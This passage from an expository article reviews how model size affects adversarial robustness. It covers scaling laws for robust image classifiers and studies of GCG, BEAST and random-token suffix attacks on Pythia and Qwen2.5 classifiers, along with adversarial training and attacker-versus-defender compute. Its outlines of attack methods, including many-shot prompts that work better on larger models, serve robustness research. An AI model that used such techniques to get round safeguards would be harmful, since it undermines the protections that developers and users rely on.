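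On a data set that combined the 16 strongest directions with the faint ones and left out everything between, an ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy and a robust one 35%. In this altered data set, an attacker can destroy the information that generalises easily, and adding units to the network would not change that.

### What the scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict how performance changes with size, data or computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10. They varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million synthetic images, as well as the size of the network, from 36 to 266 million parameters. For the best models at each level of computation, AutoAttack accuracy grew in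 proportion to

(computation)^0.01.

With this exponent, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which turns 60% into 61.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues report that ordinary training gains much more from computation, but do not give a matching exponent.

The formula works better as a description of their runs than as a forecast, because the runs cover only a hundredfold range of computation and rounding such a small exponent greatly changes the forecast. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% would take about 10^18 times as much computation if the exponent is exactly 0.01, but about 10^12 times as much if it is 0.015. Their best model reached 60.1%, and they could not reproduce a published result of 63.6% with what seemed to be the same recipe. They also found that network size mattered more when the synthetic images were included, so a lack of data probably caused part of the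 flatness.

Bartoldson et al. followed with 238 training runs and far more data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images, which came from generators of varying quality. Each network saw almost every image only once. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their fitted law is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The loss mixes performance on clean and attacked images. A second fit converts it into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than AutoAttack accuracy:

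accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

The law lets us vary size and data separately, at least in theory. The table gives the predicted accuracy, and every value except the one in the top left cell is an extrapolation.

| Parameters | 100 million images | 1 billion images | Unlimited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 74.5% | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| 3.16 billion | 76.4% | 80.8% | 87.1% |
| Unlimited | 79.1% | 83.5% | 89.8% |

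Increasing the number of parameters tenfold adds 1.9 points, while increasing the number of images tenfold from the same starting point adds 4.4. Even an infinitely large network would stay below 80% with 100 million images. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of data, since each new image also adds a training step and the law does not separate the two effects.

The best way to use more computation, according to the law, is to enlarge the network and the data set at roughly the same rate. Bartoldson et al. tested this against the previous record holder, a 2023 network with 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.7%. With the same amount of computation, they trained a network less than a third as large on more images, and it reached 71.6%.

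### The ceiling and what people can see

The constant 0.48 in the fitted law limits robust accuracy to about 90%, assuming perfect synthetic images. With images as good as those from Bartoldson et al.'s better generators, the limit drops to about 84%. A different formula they fitted to the same kind of data gives a limit of about 87% for perfect images. They estimate that reaching human-level accuracy with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10^21 for their own best network.

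To find out why there is a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 test images that network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the altered images and got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy comes to 90.5%, very close to the ceiling in the law.

Many of the network's errors were reasonable. Bartoldson et al. judged that 727 of the altered images no longer matched their labels. In 39% of those, the network and most of the human judges chose the same wrong class because the attack had, for example, given a cat the features of a bird. Without these 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The choice of benchmark does not explain the remaining 17-point gap.

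The close match at 90% deserves some caution because three judges from one laboratory are a small sample and the ceiling shifts by several points depending on the formula. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so the human figure isn't strictly robust accuracy, and an attack designed to fool people might lower it.

### Records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 comparison by Bunzel, reports that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model at a radius of 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 with a technique called MeanSparse. The model scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the network of Bartoldson et al. first, with a lower score of 73.71%. Both networks have the same architecture, with about 366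 million parameters.

The table traces the earlier records and some other notable results.

| Year | Architecture | Parameters | Added training images | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wide residual network | tens of millions | none | 44% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | none | 53.1% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 500,000 photographs | 59.5% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 266 million | 1 million synthetic | 63.6% |
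| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million synthetic | 73.7% |

Networks and training datasets grew together over these years, and training methods improved, so the overall trend does not show how much each contributed. Two comparisons are more informative. In 2019, a smaller network trained with extra photographs beat a larger one trained without them by more than 6 points. Between 2021 and 2023, robust accuracy rose by 7 points with essentially the same architecture, as researchers used more and better synthetic images.

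The 2024 network is barely overparameterised by the usual definition. It has about 1.2 parameters per distinct synthetic image, whereas the undefended WideResNet-28-10 that Salvatore and colleagues attacked has more than 700 per training image. From 2021 to 2024, the networks in the table grew by less than 40% while the number of synthetic images grew 300-fold, so the networks became much less overparameterised.

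Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 defended models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, CIFAR-10 models defended at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 were 7.6 points less accurate on clean images, and defended ImageNet models were 8.5 points less accurate. The record defended model on CIFAR-10 was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier of any design.

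At the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, the 30 models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 46.7% robust accuracy. Much larger training runs have done better. In 2024 Zeyu Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on roughly a billion web images, and reported about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Bubeck and Sellke forecast that good robust ImageNet models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, and that network has a tenth of the lower figure. The result neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, because whether 71% counts as "good" is subjective. Bubeck and Sellke also assumed 14 million training images. For a billion images, the same calculation gives roughly 0.7 to 7 trillion parameters. However, the calculation applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, and a network trained on each of a billion images only a few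 times may never do so.

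## Language models of increasing size

The largest adversarially trained image classifiers have about a billion parameters. Many language models have more, so experiments on text can test the effect of size over a wider range. These experiments need different definitions of a small change and a successful attack, because text is not made of numbers that an attacker can alter slightly.

### What counts as a small change to text

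A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only replace tokens or add new ones, not shift them by 8/255 as with pixel values, so the perturbation radius becomes a count, such as ten added tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten, far too many to try.

The gradient is also less useful for attacking text than for attacking images. It predicts the effect of a tiny change to a token's numerical representation, but replacing the token changes that representation by much more. Attacks on text therefore combine gradients or guesses with a search. A longer search usually finds a better attack, so a success rate means little unless we know how much computation the attacker used.

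Added words can also change the correct answer, as when a sentence appended to a film review reverses its verdict. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając et al., 2024) mostly avoids this problem by studying classification tasks such as spam detection, since a spam email is still spam after someone adds a few stray tokens to the end. An open-ended reply has no such label, so a person or another model has to judge whether the attack worked.

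### Models, tasks and attacks

That report was a precursor to the largest study of the question, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). The study used ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens by the same procedure, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size. It also used models from Qwen2.5, a more capable and less transparent family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

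To turn each model into a classifier, the researchers replaced its output layer and trained it for three passes through 20,000 labelled examples. The resulting Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy across training runs.

| Task | Question | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
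| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Do these two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |

Qwen2.5 did the first four tasks and one generative task, in which the correct response is a refusal.

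Three attacks added tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken tries random sets of ten tokens until one works. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to improve ten tokens step by step. BEAST builds a sequence of 25 tokens without using gradients. Howe and colleagues checked a sample of the altered texts by hand to make sure the correct answers had not changed. The password and word-length tasks are constructed so that the added tokens cannot change the correct answer.

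They measure the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified examples that the attack turns into errors. A larger model can't improve this figure merely by classifying clean text better. Differences in clean accuracy had complicated Borji's results on images. Accuracy under attack is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate, so a model with 95% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has 76% accuracy under attack.

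### Size without safety training

On IMDB, size seemed to help a great deal. GCG succeeded on almost every review against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. But on Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

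These comparisons used only two or ten GCG steps, depending on the task, because longer attacks would have pushed many success rates close to 100% and hidden any differences. So even the favourable IMDB result shows resistance only to a short attack.

The precursor suggests that the trend is so uneven because robustness varies widely between versions of the same model. Howe and colleagues took several versions of each Pythia model of up to about a billion parameters, all saved during the last 3% of pretraining, and trained each version on the same classification tasks. The variation between versions, together with the random choices in fine-tuning and in the attack, could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase.

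They think that training can reach many solutions that do about equally well on clean text, that only some of these are robust, and that model size has little influence on which one training reaches. The theorems on implicit bias involve the same gap between robust solutions existing and training finding them. This explanation also weakens any single comparison between two Pythia sizes, because the developers pretrained each size only once, so a difference in robustness could come from the particular run rather than from size.

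### Counting the attacker's compute

To compare attacks on models of different sizes, Howe and colleagues counted arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, and computing gradients takes another 4N. Pretraining on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10¹² × N operations, and they expressed the number of operations in each attack as a share of this total.

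An attacker who runs GCG on a 500-token email computes one gradient per step and then tests 128 candidate changes. For a model with N parameters, each step takes about 131,000 × N operations if the model reprocesses the whole email every time. A run of 128 steps takes about 16.8 million × N operations, or 0.0009% of pretraining compute. Pretraining compute is also proportional to N, so the same number of steps is the same share of it at every Pythia size.

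The success rate rose smoothly as the attacker spent more. Howe and colleagues fitted this relationship with

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(attack compute) + b,

where p is the success rate. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and doubling the attack compute multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. A smaller slope a means that extra compute gains the attacker less.

They fitted *a* for each model and then fitted a second line to see how *a* changes with model size. The table shows the change in *a* for each tenfold increase in parameters. R², in brackets, is the share of the variation in *a* that the second line explains. A dash means they report no fit.

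| Task | Pythia, GCG | Pythia, BEAST | Qwen2.5, GCG | Qwen2.5, BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.42 (0.78) | – | – | – |
| Helpful | −0.33 (0.80) | – | – | – |
| Harmless | −0.24 (0.18) | −0.09 (0.06) | +0.11 (0.04) | −0.24 (0.47) |
| Spam | −0.08 (0.09) | +0.14 (0.25) | −0.46 (0.33) | +0.25 (0.32) |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 (0.00) | – | – | – |
| WordLength | +0.07 (0.02) | – | – | – |

For example, suppose an attack on an IMDB classifier succeeds 10% of the time and a = 1. Doubling the attack compute doubles the odds of success, which raises the success rate to 18%. For a model ten times as large, the fitted change of −0.42 gives a = 0.58, so doubling the compute would raise a 10% success rate to only 14%.

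Eight of the twelve slopes are negative, which favours larger models. But size explains more than half of the variation in only two cases, and each Qwen2.5 line is fitted to only four or five models. On Spam, extra compute helped GCG less against larger models of both families, but it helped BEAST more, so the direction of the effect can depend on the attack. Howe and colleagues also warn that the straight lines can mislead. They think larger Qwen2.5 models resist GCG better on Harmless despite the positive slope.

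### Adversarial training on text

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. They strengthened the attack from round to round. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

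Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient. However, they were less compute-efficient because each round takes more computation. A round for the model with 6.7 billion parameters takes about 54 times as much computation as one for the model with 124 million, and the larger model did not reduce the number of rounds by that factor. Large models that started out more robust kept their lead, but all sizes improved at similar rates, so training did not widen the gap.

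Sample efficiency is more valuable when attacked examples are scarce, for instance when people have to write them. Howe and colleagues made this point in the precursor and expected the advantage of large models to be greatest in such cases.

Larger models were also more robust to some attacks they had not been trained on. When Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small models stopped improving. But when the tokens came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust. A model might learn to ignore added tokens near the end of a text without learning to ignore them elsewhere.

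Training on a weak attack gave less consistent results. In the earlier study, training against random tokens protected only the larger models from GCG. The later study used a much longer GCG attack and found that small models gained more from this training than large ones. The apparent benefit of size can therefore reverse when the attacker uses more compute.

### What happens when both sides double their compute

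Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides directly. They counted the defender's compute as the cost of finding attacks on the training examples plus the cost of training on them. For the attacker, they counted the compute needed to reach a 2% success rate on a single input. If A is the attack compute and D is the defence compute, a straight line on logarithmic axes corresponds to

A = c × Dˢ,

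where s is the slope of the line and c is a constant. Doubling the adversarial training multiplies the attacker's cost by 2ˢ. At s = 1 the two sides keep pace, and below 1 the attacker gains whenever both double their compute. Howe and colleagues report slopes below 1 at every model size they studied, and even less favourable ones when the attack differs from the one used in training. They do not give a value for each model.

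If s = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, a defender who doubles the compute used for adversarial training forces an attacker to use 1.41 times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker who also doubles their compute has 1.41 times what they need. If a = 1, the odds of success rise by the same factor, and the success rate goes from 2% to 2.8%. After ten doublings, each side uses 1,024 times as much compute. The attacker needs only 32 times the original amount to stay at 2%, and the 32-fold surplus raises the success rate to about 40%.

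This calculation keeps the model fixed. Howe and colleagues expect the balance to change as models grow, because the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left when attack compute and adversarial training compute are plotted as shares of pretraining compute. With the same share used for adversarial training, an attacker needs a larger share to succeed against a larger model. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it.

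Part of this is because larger models take more compute to run. Suppose a developer makes a Pythia model ten times as large and uses the same share of pretraining compute for adversarial training. The defence then takes ten times as much compute, and so does an attack with the same number of steps. Both sides' compute would therefore grow equally even if the lines did not move, and any upward movement would put the defender ahead. If the developer instead kept the original model and used ten times as much compute for adversarial training, the attacker would need only 3.2 times as much compute with s = 0.5.

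However, the developer also needs compute to pretrain the larger model and to run it every time someone uses it. The calculation also depends on the Pythia models all being trained on the same amount of text. If a developer trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, pretraining takes a hundred times as much compute, and so does adversarial training if it remains a constant share of pretraining compute. Each attack step still takes only ten times as much, so the attacker's compute would grow as fast as the developer's only if the attack needed ten times as many steps.

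An earlier version of the study, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), noted that an attack took orders of magnitude less compute in absolute terms than adversarial training. This comparison overstates the defender's disadvantage, since adversarial training protects every input while the attacker must spend compute on each one. However, an attacker may need only one success.

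### Data, safety training and reasoning time

Outside controlled families such as Pythia, language models of different sizes usually differ in more than parameter count, for example in their training data. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion. They suspect that Qwen2.5's huge data set, much of it generated by larger models, is one reason why robustness varied less with size than it did in Pythia. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same alignment method. They found that size helped considerably against a gradient-based attack that required a lot of compute, but much less against an attack that required little.

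Safety training can have a larger effect than size. In the earlier version of their study, Howe and colleagues found that greater size reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on IMDB from 99% to 15% at best. Adversarial training that used less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to 2%. Comparing a small model that has had little safety training with a large one that has had a lot would therefore make size appear responsible for much of the effect of training.

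A model can be given more reasoning time, meaning more computation to work through a problem before it answers, without adding parameters. Howe and colleagues cite work by Wojciech Zaremba and others suggesting that more reasoning time can reliably improve robustness. Reasoning time does not affect Howe and colleagues' own results, because their classifiers answer in a single pass. In a chatbot that is larger and also reasons for longer, the effects of size and reasoning time would be hard to separate.

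Newer models also tend to accept longer prompts, which may make them less robust. Cem Anil and others found in 2024 that attacks which fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often work better on larger models. Howe and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether the number of examples causes this or models built for long prompts are easier to attack.

### Whether language models are overparameterised

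In pretraining, a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so each token is a training example. By this count, none of the models here is overparameterised. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 750.

Whether a language model is overparameterised depends on what counts as an example, since neighbouring tokens are far from independent. If each passage of 2,048 tokens counts as one example, the largest Pythia model has about 80 parameters per example. If each token counts as one, n is 300 billion, and nd exceeds the number of parameters in every one of these models even if the effective dimension d is only 1. The law of robustness then gives no reason to think that any of them is large enough for a smooth fit to be possible. The law may not apply to pretraining anyway, since a model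 is trained on most of its text only a few times.

In fine-tuning, by contrast, there are 20,000 labelled examples, and the Pythia classifiers have between about 380 and 580,000 parameters per example. All of them are heavily overparameterised for the classification task, and the largest has far more parameters per example than the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which had about 700 per image and no robust accuracy. Robustness still did not improve consistently across this range. On WordLength, where a program generates the labels and there is no labelling noise to fit, it did not improve at all.

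This is evidence against the hopeful argument, but it does not test the theorems directly. The theorems mostly concern networks that start from random weights, whereas these classifiers start from weights pretrained on 300 billion tokens of text. Three passes of fine-tuning at a low learning rate may change those weights very little. If so, much of a classifier's fragility could come from pretraining, when the model was not overparameterised.
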